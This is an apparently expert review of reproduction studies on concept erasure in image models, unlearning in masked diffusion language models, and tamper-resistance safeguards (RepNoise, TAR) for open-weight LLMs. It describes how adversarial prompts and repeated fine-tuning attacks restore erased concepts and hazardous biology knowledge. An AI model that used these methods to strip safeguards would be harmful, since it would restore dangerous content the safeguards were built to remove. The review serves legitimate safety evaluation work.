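Counting models instead of combinations, and assuming one model per concept, five methods and 19 concepts make 95 models. Seven of those were released checkpoints, 36 came from as-is runs and 52 from adapted runs. Pham and colleagues write in their introduction that many erasure methods come with public weights, but they used such weights only for ESD.

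The paper's list of six styles names the painter Tyler Edlin twice, and the ICLR version repeats the mistake. The missing name is Kilian Eng, who has a row in the paper's image grids and a file among the weights that Gandikota and colleagues released. Anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the text alone would test only five styles. The settings for Safe Latent Diffusion are also unclear, because the results are labeled with the Medium preset but the appendix lists the values for Max.

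### The results

The percentages below show how often the classifier or the celebrity detector recognised the erased concept. The preprint by Pham and colleagues has the figures for all seven methods.

| Method | Objects, before test | Objects, after test | Actors, before test | Actors, after test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
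| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Negative prompts | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Average | 9.89 | 57.94 | 8.2 | 65.6 |

The base model scored 77.9% on objects and 90.9% on the actors. Erasure lowered the average for objects to 9.89%, and the test raised it to 57.94%. The two methods that do not change the weights raise both averages. For the five that do, the average went from 3.5% to 50.0%.

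The ICLR paper gives higher averages for objects, 13.68% before the test and 68.8% after it. It describes these as averages "across all methods", but they cover only the four methods in the main text: ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The team moved the other three to an appendix to save space. Those three are the methods whose object models all came from adapted runs, so the published average is more reliable than the preprint's. The preprint also gives the wrong average for actors after the test. Its figure of 67.13% is correct for the four methods, but the seven figures in its table average 65.6%.

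The adapted runs apparently did not produce the headline result. On objects, ESD and UCE, which were run as-is, recovered to about 60%, while the three adapted methods recovered to between 40% and 46%. Leaving out the adapted runs would therefore make the finding stronger. This does not show that adaptation makes a model harder to break, because the methods themselves differ. On the actors, the only as-is run was Selective Amnesia's, and its 67.1% falls within the range of the adapted runs.

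For art styles, the judges' average rating was 1.31 for images from the erased models and 3.7 after the test. For nudity, the average number of exposed body parts fell from 99.75 in the base model to 26.21 in the erased ones, then rose to 170.93 after the test. The last figure is higher than the base model's, probably because many I2P prompts do not ask for nudity, whereas the test aims at it directly.

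The nudity figures also allow a check on the measurements. If 99.75 is an average over the eight parts of the body in the charts, the base model's total is 798. Gandikota and colleagues reported 796 for the same model and the same prompts, so the two teams' measurements agree almost exactly. (They describe the 796 as images. Pham and colleagues found exposed body parts in only 382 of the base model's images, so the 796 is more likely a count of body parts.)

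### Rebuilt ESD models that erased too well

ESD's object erasure is one of the few cases where rebuilt models can be compared with published results. Gandikota and colleagues had erased the same ten objects from the same base model, generated 500 images of each and used the same type of classifier. Average accuracy for the base model was nearly the same, at 78.2% in the ESD paper and 77.9% in Pham and colleagues' test. The erased models differed much more, with average accuracy on the erased object of 12.6% in the ESD paper and 0.2% in the rebuilt models.

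Most of the gap comes from a few objects. The ESD paper reports 54.2% for churches and notes that its method tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. The rebuilt model scored 0.8%. For parachutes, the figures were 23.8% and 0.0%. With 500 images, chance differences between batches account for only about four percentage points, so the models themselves must have behaved differently.

The two teams worded their prompts slightly differently ("an image of a" and "A photo of a"), which can affect results for individual objects. The base model's accuracy on cassette players, for example, was 15.6% in one study and 6.4% in the other. But the wording barely changed the base model's average, so it probably doesn't explain a drop from 54.2% to 0.8%. A difference in training is more likely. Pham and colleagues say they used the parameters that the ESD authors suggested, but don't list them.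 The project's guide, by Gandikota and colleagues, offers four choices of layers to train, so even running ESD unmodified requires some decisions. The public code may also have changed after the paper's experiments.

This mismatch weakens the link between the rebuilt models and the published ones, but it does not favour the critics. Bringing churches back would have been no achievement if the team had rebuilt ESD with too little training. But the team's models suppressed the named objects better than the originals did, and the test still raised the average to 60.1%.

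The extra strength may also have done more damage to other objects. In the ESD paper, erasing one object lowered the average accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Pham and colleagues do not report the same measurement for their rebuilt models, so the damage cannot be compared.

### Churches in Selective Amnesia

Selective Amnesia did worst on churches. After erasure, the classifier still recognised a church in 56.2% of the images, compared with 79.6% for the base model, and the test raised that figure by only 9.4 percentage points. The method's average across all ten objects is 10.6%, but it falls to 5.5% for the nine other than churches.

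Heng and Soh published Selective Amnesia scripts only for the two actors and nudity. For objects, Pham and colleagues adapted those scripts, using pictures of kangaroos as the substitute images and training the layers outside cross-attention. Selective Amnesia's failure to erase churches could therefore come from the method, the choice of kangaroos, the choice of layers, or settings, such as the penalty coefficient, that suited other concepts.

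The same adaptation brought chain saws and English springer spaniels down to 0.0%, so it was not broken in general. Churches were also the hardest object for ESD to erase in the ESD paper's own experiments, at 54.2%, close to Selective Amnesia's 56.2%. Churches may be difficult to erase because so many pictures of towns contain one. However, the rebuilt versions of ESD and Ablating Concepts both brought churches below 1%.

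These results do not separate the effect of the method from that of the adaptation. Repeating the church run with a closer substitute, such as ordinary houses, and then with different layers would be a reasonable start. Until someone does that, the 56.2% describes only one adapted run and should not be used to rank methods. The actor results are a fairer basis for judging Selective Amnesia because they come from Heng and Soh's own scripts. The detector recognised Brad Pitt in none of the erased model's images and Angelina Jolie in 9.6%. After the test, the figures were 66.6% and 67.7%.

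### Models too damaged to test

Forget-Me-Not appears to have the opposite result for churches, scoring 0.0% both before and after the test. English springers had the same scores, and chain saws went from 0.0% to 0.2%. On these numbers alone, Forget-Me-Not looks like the only method that truly removed churches from the model.

The classifier, however, gives the same zero to a good picture of something else and to a ruined picture. Pham and colleagues therefore asked these models for an unrelated picture, one in the style of Van Gogh. The images had visual defects and did not show his style. The models had lost much of their general ability, so their failure to draw a church is poor evidence of precise erasure. One prompt and a few sample pictures are weak evidence of how far the damage went, but they are enough to show that the erasure was not a clear success.

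The cause of the damage is harder to determine. Pham and colleagues tuned Forget-Me-Not until it erased effectively, but they mention no requirement that the model still draw other things well. Tuning this way can easily go too far. They also seem to have used the same settings for all ten objects, 100 epochs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. These settings left golf balls recognisable in 22.6% of images but wrecked the church model, which suggests that some objects needed gentler training and others needed more. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the appendix does not say how many images there were, so another team could not repeat these runs exactly.

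The test largely failed on Selective Amnesia's nudity model, where the average number of exposed body parts rose only from 2.5 to 5. This model had also become worse at drawing unrelated things, but Pham and colleagues had made it by running Heng and Soh's script unchanged. The damage is therefore better evidence about Selective Amnesia, at least in its released form, than the ruined church is about Forget-Me-Not. It still isn't conclusive, because Pham and colleagues had no released model to compare with their own.

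The team reports only a few such failures of the test, adding one setting of Safe Latent Diffusion to the models already mentioned. Their tables show a few more possible failures. Selective Amnesia's chain saws rose from 0.0% to only 2.0%, and its English springers from 0.0% to 8.2%, although the base model scored 68.6% and 93.6% on these objects. The paper includes no check for damage in those two models, so they may be broken, or the erasure may have been more thorough than usual. The paper's claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong for these cases. It holds for each method on at least some concepts, which refutes a general promise of permanent removal but does not show that the erasure could be undone in every model in the study.

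A score after the test can also be low because the base model's score was low. The classifier recognised cassette players in only 6.4% of the base model's images, so ESD's 6.2% after the test is an almost complete recovery, even though it looks like a failure compared with the scores for other objects.

### What the released models add

The strongest reason to trust the study's main finding is that it doesn't depend on the rebuilt models. Of the seven methods, ESD came with the boldest claim. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that its erasure could not be circumvented even by a user with access to the weights. Pham and colleagues tested that claim on weights from Gandikota's team, so no mistake in rebuilding can explain the results. They ran the test for six art styles and for nudity, and circumvented the erasure in both experiments. In the art experiment, the judges rated the restored images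 closer to the real artists' styles than images from the base model.

The released models were also the right versions of ESD for each concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity. The file names in their release match that advice for all six styles and for nudity, and Pham and colleagues report using the models accordingly. Testing ESD-x on nudity would have been unfair to the method. For the actors, which have no released models, Pham and colleagues chose ESD-u. That choice is debatable, because an actor's name works in a prompt much as a painter's does, so the reasoning behind the advice on styles might favour ESD-x.

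All seven released models have an erasure strength of 1, the lowest of the three that Gandikota and colleagues tried for nudity. The result for the released nudity model therefore does not show how a model with a higher erasure strength would have performed.

Almost all the rebuilt models also passed a basic check of whether they had stopped producing the erased concept when a prompt named it. Before the test, the five methods that change weights lowered average accuracy on objects from 77.9% to between 0.04% and 10.6%, and accuracy on the actors from 90.9% to below 5%. A model that still produced the concept whenever a prompt named it would most likely have come from a failed run. The Selective Amnesia model for churches was the only one that clearly failed the check. For Forget-Me-Not, passing is weak evidence that the rebuild worked, because the team tuned those models until they passed.

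The rebuilt ESD models passed more easily than the published ones, so passing also doesn't establish that a rebuilt model matches the original. It does rule out the most basic objection, that the critics tested models in which nothing had been erased. The as-is runs of UCE extend the finding to a second method with little room for error in the rebuilding, because UCE involves no training.

Pham, Cohen and Hegde later joined Gandikota and Bau on the 2025 study by Lu and colleagues. They again found that models erased with ESD and UCE could still produce the erased concept, this time even in response to the original prompt. They also found that a method can withstand adversarial prompts but fail a different kind of test. A score of 0.0% on one test would therefore be weak evidence of complete removal, even if the model were undamaged.

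## Reports of erasure results that could not be reproduced

Almost every method that Pham and colleagues rebuilt produced a model that passed their basic check, but other teams have run published code and failed to get the published result. One account of such a failure is a brief remark from 2023 about UCE and nudity. Another, from October 2026, concerns an unlearning method for language models and includes enough figures to rule out several explanations.

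### UCE and nudity

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding a few words to the front of a prompt could make an erased model produce what it was supposed to have lost. The study included only methods with public code and reproducible results, which were ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion. UCE qualified only for art styles. The UCE paper had also applied the method to inappropriate content, but Zhang and colleagues "could not replicate their results in that case" and left UCE out of those tests.

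The remark includes no settings, scores or description of what went wrong. The model may have kept producing nudity or become bad at drawing everything else. It is also unclear which claim failed. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their edit makes inappropriate images less likely, so teams could disagree about whether a modest reduction counts as a success.

Chance is an unlikely cause, because erasure with UCE involves no randomness. The two teams more likely used different concept wording, preserve lists, weights for the extra term that the printed formula omits, or prompts and detectors for measurement. Such weights can vary a lot. RECE, a later method that also edits model weights with a formula, uses a regularisation weight of 0.1 for nudity and 0.001 for art styles. Its model card, *Model zoo of Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, lists these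 values and warns that some settings have changed since the paper.

The admission rule guards against testing models in which nothing was erased, but it also determines which methods receive a score. Under attack, ESD produced nudity for 76% of the test prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion for 82% and Forget-Me-Not for 98%. UCE has no score. A method whose result nobody can reproduce therefore avoids the bad score that a method with usable code and weak erasure receives.

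This selection could bias a survey of the field in either direction, because the missing methods may be weak ones whose published results were too good or strong ones with poor instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't list the methods they tried and rejected, so a reader can't tell how many there were. Selective Amnesia, for example, is not among the five, although Pham and colleagues ran its nudity script unchanged.

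Zhang and colleagues also do not define "reproducible", and their results for Van Gogh suggest that they applied the rule loosely. They generated images from 50 prompts for his paintings and used a classifier to identify the artist. Without any attack, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 2% of the images from ESD, 10% from Forget-Me-Not, 12% from Ablating Concepts and 62% from UCE. The attack raised UCE's figure to 94%, but most of those successes did not depend on it. Zhang and colleagues also state that they first confirmed that the erased models could not produce the unwanted images, which seems inconsistent with UCE's 62%. Their UCE models may have been weak at erasing styles as well as nudity.

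Others did obtain UCE models for nudity. Pham and colleagues ran the UCE script unmodified in the same year and kept the result in their study. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, lists UCE among its eight open-source baselines, and seven of its nine authors were on the 2023 team. The AdvUnlearn model card marks UCE as covering nudity. The list does not explain what had changed since the failed attempt. A third-party collection, *Unlearned (concept-erased) diffusion checkpoints*, now also includes a UCE nudity model, which the collectors did not train themselves.

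Later scores conflict on whether UCE works on nudity, so the existence of these models doesn't settle the question. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) counts 35 failures in 200 prompts for UCE and 137 for the base model, while *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) gives them nudity scores of 0.514 and 0.515. UCE's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the 2023 remark.

### Masked Diffusion Unlearning

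*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a failed attempt to reproduce published results. The results were for Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), which Lee, Jeong and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, rather than generating text from left to right. At each step it uses the question and the words already in place. The two teams used two open models of this kind, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

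MDU trains such a model to answer as if it had not seen the question. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ from the forget set, the program replaces a random share of the answer with blanks, which leaves a partly masked answer $y_t$. The model in training predicts the missing words with the question visible. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the same words with the question masked as well, and this second prediction is the "anchor". Training pulls the first prediction towards the anchor by minimising

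$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i\in M_t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_t)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{anchor}}\big)\right], \qquad p_{\text{anchor}} \propto p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,m,y_t)^{\tau}.$$

Here $M_t$ is the set of blanks, $m$ is the masked question, $\theta_0$ are the frozen weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The setting $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\tau=1$, the anchor is the frozen model's prediction without the question. At $\tau=0$, the anchor gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, so the model learns to output noise. Lee and colleagues note the resemblance to ESD. If a retain set is available, the method adds an ordinary training loss on it.

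Both teams used two benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom make up the forget set. The experimenter must first fine-tune a model on all 200. With RWKU, the experimenter tries to make a model forget real people, such as Stephen King or Confucius, starting from the public versions of LLaDA and Dream.

### What the release lacked

The MDU release does not include the fine-tuned TOFU models, the code for fine-tuning them, or any unlearned model, so anyone running the unlearning script must supply a starting checkpoint.

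Lee and colleagues do give the training settings for that checkpoint, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and 1,000 epochs for LLaDA or 300 for Dream. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so at 16 questions per update, the LLaDA run takes about 250,000 updates. The unlearning runs that Garber and Tirer tried for MDU took between 75 and 300 updates. Recreating the missing checkpoint therefore takes far more work than the unlearning they wanted to test.

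The re-run used its own starting models, fine-tuned with a different library, and their scores were fairly close to the originals. The usual metric, Rouge-L, measures how much of a reference answer reappears, in the same order, in the model's answer. On the forget questions, before any unlearning, LLaDA scored 0.822 in the re-run and 0.884 in the original paper, while Dream scored 0.931 in the re-run and 0.954 in the original.

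For RWKU, the missing files are the training texts. The released scripts refer to two sets of texts about each person, one generated by LLaDA and one by Dream, but neither set is public. Garber and Tirer instead used the benchmark's public texts, which consist of 582 question-and-answer pairs per person generated by a Llama model. The release also includes an RWKU evaluation script for Dream but none for LLaDA.

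The paper by Lee and colleagues also gives no learning rate and no number of epochs or steps for the unlearning stage, either for MDU or for the six methods they compare it with. It does report the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the limit on gradient size. Garber and Tirer mention a "suggested configuration" in the code, so the repository presumably has default values, but these may not be the values used to produce the published table.

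A smaller ambiguity concerns the baselines. Lee and colleagues say that on TOFU they added the same retain loss to every method. Two of their baselines are gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the forget set, and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain loss. If this were literally true, the two would be the same method, but the paper reports different scores for them.

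The number of epochs greatly affects the result, and someone who guessed one epoch would conclude that MDU does almost nothing. Garber and Tirer tracked 7,211 blanks in the forget answers while they trained LLaDA with MDU's loss. At the start, the model gave the correct word more than 90% probability at 92% of these blanks. That share was still 90% after one epoch, fell to 56% after three and 36% after six, and then stopped falling.

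Garber and Tirer explain the slow start with the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the model. If $q$ is the model's probability distribution for a blank and $p$ is the anchor's, the gradient for the score of word $k$ is

$$q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right).$$

When the model is nearly certain of one word, $q_k$ is close to zero for all the others, so their gradients almost vanish. For the memorised word, the two terms in the bracket cancel. Reversing the distributions in the divergence gives a gradient of $q_k - p_k$, which stays large. In a simplified example with LLaDA's vocabulary, a word with 99.9% probability has a gradient of 0.019 under MDU's loss and 0.999 under the reversed one.

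The missing starting checkpoint matters more than its small part in the recipe suggests, because MDU's early progress depends on how firmly the model has memorised the answers. Two fine-tuned models with similar Rouge-L scores could need quite different numbers of updates to unlearn those answers. Garber and Tirer did not test this directly.

### Code that does something else

Some of the released code conflicts with the paper by Lee and colleagues. Each step of the printed algorithm takes one example to forget and one to retain, and adds the two losses. The released script merges the two sets and shuffles them, so each row is an example of only one kind. If the retain set is the other 180 authors, which TOFU calls retain90, it is nine times as large as the forget set, and only about one row in ten is about forgetting. Running the script unchanged would therefore balance forgetting and retention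 very differently from following the printed algorithm.

By default, the script loads retain_perturbed instead of retain90. TOFU provides retain_perturbed for evaluation, and the file contains reworded and altered answers. Training on this file may raise the retain scores without preserving the model's other knowledge equally well. The release doesn't show which file was used for the published scores.

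Garber and Tirer changed the default to retain90 and restored the pairing of forget and retain examples before running the official code on TOFU. Both corrections are sensible, but they mean the run used an adapted version of the code.

The paper's terminology could also mislead someone who rewrites the method from the text. Lee and colleagues call their loss "forward" KL divergence, but most of the literature uses that name for the reverse of their loss. A programmer who relied on the name instead of the equation would train with the reversed loss, which Garber and Tirer propose as an improvement.

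A further conflict concerns the Rouge-L score. Lee and colleagues define it as F1, but their released evaluation scripts compute recall. Recall is the share of the reference answer that reappears in the model's answer. Precision is the share of the model's answer that comes from the reference, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall and F1 can differ greatly when the reference answer is short. For the TOFU question about who wrote *The Goldfinch*, the reference answer is "Donna Tartt". The output of Garber and Tirer's own model was a ten-word sentence ending in her name. Its recall is 1 because it contains both reference words, but its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33.

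Garber and Tirer could not tell which version produced the published numbers, but the scores point to recall. On TOFU's general-knowledge questions, the LLaDA model before unlearning scored 0.835 in the original paper and 0.840 in the re-run, which used recall. If the model answers such questions in full sentences, as the *Goldfinch* example suggests, F1 should have been far lower. The error is therefore probably in the paper's definition, not in its table.

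### How "Answer: C" became A

Since RWKU starts from public models, both teams scored the same model files before unlearning anything, so any difference between those scores must come from the evaluation. For LLaDA, the scores on the forget questions differed by at most 0.04, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lee and colleagues reported 0.395 and Garber and Tirer got 0.680.

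Each MMLU question has four options, A to D. The released script has the model generate a few tokens and takes the first character as its choice. The prompt includes the cue "Answer:" to make the model reply with a letter. In RWKU's official script, the cue comes after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model only has to continue with the letter. In the MDU release, the cue comes at the end of the user's message, so the model has to start the reply itself.

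Dream outputs a bare letter in both cases, and its score barely changes, at 0.740 with the MDU placement and 0.760 with the official one. LLaDA often repeats the cue first. If it outputs "Answer: C", the script records the first character, the A of "Answer", as its choice. That output counts as wrong if the correct option is C and right if it is A.

With the MDU placement, LLaDA scored 0.400, close to the paper's 0.395. If A is correct for a quarter of the questions, a fall from 0.680 to 0.400 would mean that LLaDA repeated the cue in roughly two-thirds of its replies. The match is strong evidence that Lee and colleagues scored LLaDA this way, but not proof, because the release has no RWKU evaluation script for LLaDA.

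The error affects more than one baseline figure. Lee and colleagues use MMLU to check that unlearning leaves general ability intact, and their LLaDA scores after unlearning all lie between 0.386 and 0.418. If the scorer received most replies as A, these scores can't show whether the model kept its knowledge, and they may partly reflect how often it repeats the cue.

The official placement may not remove the problem completely. Garber and Tirer kept the first-character rule, and in their results MDU raised LLaDA's MMLU score from 0.680 to 0.730. Making a model forget Stephen King should not improve its general knowledge. The score more likely rose because unlearning changed the form of the model's replies, although Garber and Tirer don't test this.

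### Comparing the scores

The table compares the two teams' results for MDU on TOFU, both with $\tau=1$. Lower forget scores and higher retain scores are better. The answer probability is the average per-token probability that the model gives to the reference answer.

| Model and questions | Rouge-L, Lee and colleagues | Rouge-L, Garber and Tirer | Answer probability, Lee and colleagues | Answer probability, Garber and Tirer |
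| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, forget | 0.034 | 0.113 | 0.074 | 0.153 |
| LLaDA, retain | 0.511 | 0.467 | 0.485 | 0.360 |
| Dream, forget | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.000 | 0.326 |
| Dream, retain | 0.903 | 0.394 | 0.694 | 0.452 |

In their main text, Garber and Tirer attribute their figures to the official code under the suggested configuration. But in their appendix, they treat that run as separate and say that the main table uses a configuration they chose themselves. They tried several learning rates and numbers of epochs, and picked the configuration with the largest gap between forget and retain scores, provided that general knowledge had not collapsed. The appendix is more specific and probably right. If so, the figures show roughly the best that they could get from MDU at $\tau=1$.

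The two papers' results differ moderately for LLaDA and much more for Dream, which kept nearly all its other TOFU knowledge in one paper and lost more than half of it in the other. Several explanations fail to account for the Dream gap.

The starting models were too similar to explain the discrepancy. Their retain scores before unlearning were 0.966 and 0.944. Confusing F1 with recall can't explain it either, because an average recall of 0.394 would allow an average F1 of at most 0.57, even if every word in the answers had come from the reference. The answer probabilities, which don't depend on Rouge-L, also differ.

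Generation settings can change these models' scores considerably. Garber and Tirer tested the same MDU model with six combinations of answer length and number of steps, and its Dream score on questions about real authors ranged from 0.081 to 0.413. But its retain score never rose above 0.400. Chance also seems an unlikely explanation, since repeated runs of their own method varied little, though they ran MDU with only one seed.

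That leaves the learning rate, the number of epochs, the pairing of examples and the retain file used in the unlearning stage. Training on evaluation data in the retain file could produce a score like 0.903, but it should also have helped the other methods in the original paper. On Dream, those methods' retain scores are not consistently higher than in the re-run. Two of the six are lower, and the largest difference is 0.17, compared with 0.51 for MDU. This comparison is rough because the two teams tuned the methods separately. Running the MDU script once with each retain file would be a better test.

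The RWKU results also differ, but the reasons are harder to identify because the two teams trained on different texts. On the simplest forget questions, LLaDA scored 0.108 in the original paper and 0.320 in the re-run, while Dream's scores were almost identical, at 0.262 and 0.266. But on one set of questions about related people, whom Dream was supposed to remember, it scored 0.318 in the original paper and 0.064 in the re-run.

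At least one pattern did reproduce. In their re-run, Garber and Tirer found that MDU preserved less at $\tau=1$ than at $\tau=0$ on both models. This matches Lee and colleagues' table, where LLaDA's retain score falls from 0.868 at $\tau=0$ to 0.511 at $\tau=1$, but contradicts their statement that higher values of $\tau$ preserve more.

This also affects how fair the comparison is. Garber and Tirer were proposing a rival method, Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU), which reverses the divergence and hides the whole answer from the anchor. Their main tables compare EMDU with MDU at $\tau=1$, although MDU did best at a different setting in the original paper. They tried other values of $\tau$ in an appendix and report that EMDU still did better, but they did not retune the learning rate or training length for each value, and a team that wanted MDU to succeed might have searched longer.

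However, they searched the same range of settings for both methods on TOFU, and also tried giving MDU's retain loss up to five times its usual weight, which improved the retain scores but made forgetting worse. Their scores for MDU deserve more caution than their list of gaps, because most of the gaps don't depend on their own runs. Anyone can check whether the repository contains a checkpoint or whether a script computes recall.

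Garber and Tirer have not yet released their models either, but they promise to publish their fine-tuned TOFU models, the EMDU checkpoints and the evaluation scripts if their paper is accepted. With the fine-tuned models, other teams could skip the most compute-intensive step. Garber and Tirer do not promise to publish the MDU models they rebuilt, which are the ones a sceptic would want to examine. Lee and colleagues do not appear to have responded publicly or updated their code, but the criticism is only about two months old.

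### Four kinds of cause

The documented problems fall into four groups, which call for different responses from someone re-running the code.

| Cause | Cases | What a re-runner can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing files | MDU's fine-tuned models, fine-tuning code, unlearned models and RWKU training texts | Make a substitute and compare its scores with the published ones before going on |
| Missing settings | MDU's learning rate and number of epochs for unlearning | Try a range of values and report all the results |
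| Code that differs from the paper | MDU's mixing of forget and retain examples; its default retain file | Run both versions and report them separately |
| Differences in scoring | F1 or recall; the position of the MMLU cue | Score a public base model first and compare it with the published score |

The UCE failure can't go into any of these groups, because Zhang and colleagues did not say what they ran or what results they got. A few more lines giving the settings and the nudity count might have allowed UCE's developers or anyone else to find the fault.

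Scoring errors take the least compute to find because they show up before any training. The MMLU problem, for example, showed up in an unmodified model. Missing settings are harder to deal with because it is unclear when to stop searching. If none of the values tried work, the method may be at fault, or the right value may lie outside the range searched.

Running Garber and Tirer's scripts on a single unlearned checkpoint from Lee and colleagues would narrow down the cause of the Dream disagreement. If the scripts also gave that model a retain score of about 0.9, the difference would have to come from training, and if they gave it 0.4, from scoring.

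## Re-tests of safeguards whose weights were released

Two other teams that developed safeguards for language models released the weights of their finished models, which the MDU team did not. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested those weights in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found much weaker protection than the original papers had reported. Because they tested the released weights, a faulty rebuild could not explain the difference.

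Both safeguards are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further (fine-tune). Fine-tuning easily undoes most safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports that researchers have struggled to make safeguards added after a model's main training withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

### RepNoise and TAR

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed RepNoise to stop people from fine-tuning a chat model to answer harmful questions. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise at every layer, which should leave later fine-tuning with little to build on. Training minimises

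$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without this defence and scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks could still succeed.

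Anyone rebuilding RepNoise from the paper would have to guess which weight belongs to which term. Rosati and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.001$. Their equation multiplies the noise term by $\alpha$ and the ascent term by $\beta$, but their printed algorithm swaps them. Following the wrong version would make one term's weight a thousand times too large and the other's a thousand times too small. Testers who use the released checkpoint avoid this problem.

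Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is closer to concept erasure. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and to keep that knowledge from coming back. They start with an unlearning step that maps the model's representations of the forget set to random vectors. The training program then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how far the attack got, and adjusts the weights from which it started so that the next one gets less far:

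$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still scores near chance on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still does well on the retain set. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses.

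Tamirisa and colleagues measured the hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Guessing scores 25%. In their original paper, they claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks.

### Running the same attack five times

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise using the released checkpoint and the original code, data and scoring. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original attack program presented in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times.

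The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, and turning shuffling off reproduced them. But in the stronger attacks, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Running the attack code unchanged would have confirmed the original result, but that result was misleading because a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

Qi and colleagues got a similar result for TAR. They again used the original code, repeating three of the TAR paper's attacks five times each, and the published figures fell within the range of their results. The most successful run of each attack raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 60%, compared with 71.1% before TAR was applied.

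At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues ran these attacks on a second checkpoint, released in October 2024. The published TAR figures were older, so they must have come from an earlier model. Those figures fall within the new range, which suggests that the two models resist attack to a similar degree, but the evidence is weak because the range was wide enough to include very different results.

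### Biology that the question format hid

Qi and colleagues had also found that the first TAR checkpoint could score above chance on WMDP without any fine-tuning. The standard way to run WMDP is to give the model a bare question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. The checkpoint scored 24.0% this way, no better than guessing. It scored above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had either people or GPT-4o read the full replies to find the chosen answers.

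A much smaller change, adding the marker that normally opens a text and leaving the scoring as it was, also raised the first checkpoint's score, to 39.8%. The marker raised the original model's score by only about two points, so the gain was not simply the result of easier questions. The first checkpoint had evidently kept a good deal of the biology it was supposed to have lost, though not all of it, since even 45% is far below the original model's 71.1%.

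Prompt format had also distorted the MMLU scores in the MDU paper, but here it made the unlearning look more complete than it was.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the cause to their retain set. It included Magpie-Align, a general collection of instructions and replies, which contained a significant amount of forget-set material. Training was therefore reinforcing some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Magpie-Align's examples resemble chat exchanges, which may be why the knowledge showed up in chat format.

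On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced a second checkpoint in their code repository, *tamper-resistance*, and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues write that the release was independent of their work and came after they had finished testing the first checkpoint. But the two teams were in contact, and Tamirisa and colleagues cite the re-test when they describe the fault, so it is unclear which team noticed the fault first.

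### What the second checkpoint fixed and what it cost

Qi and colleagues ran many of the same tests on both checkpoints and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that TAR started from. All figures except perplexity are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology, standard format | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Hazardous biology, with the opening marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
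| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
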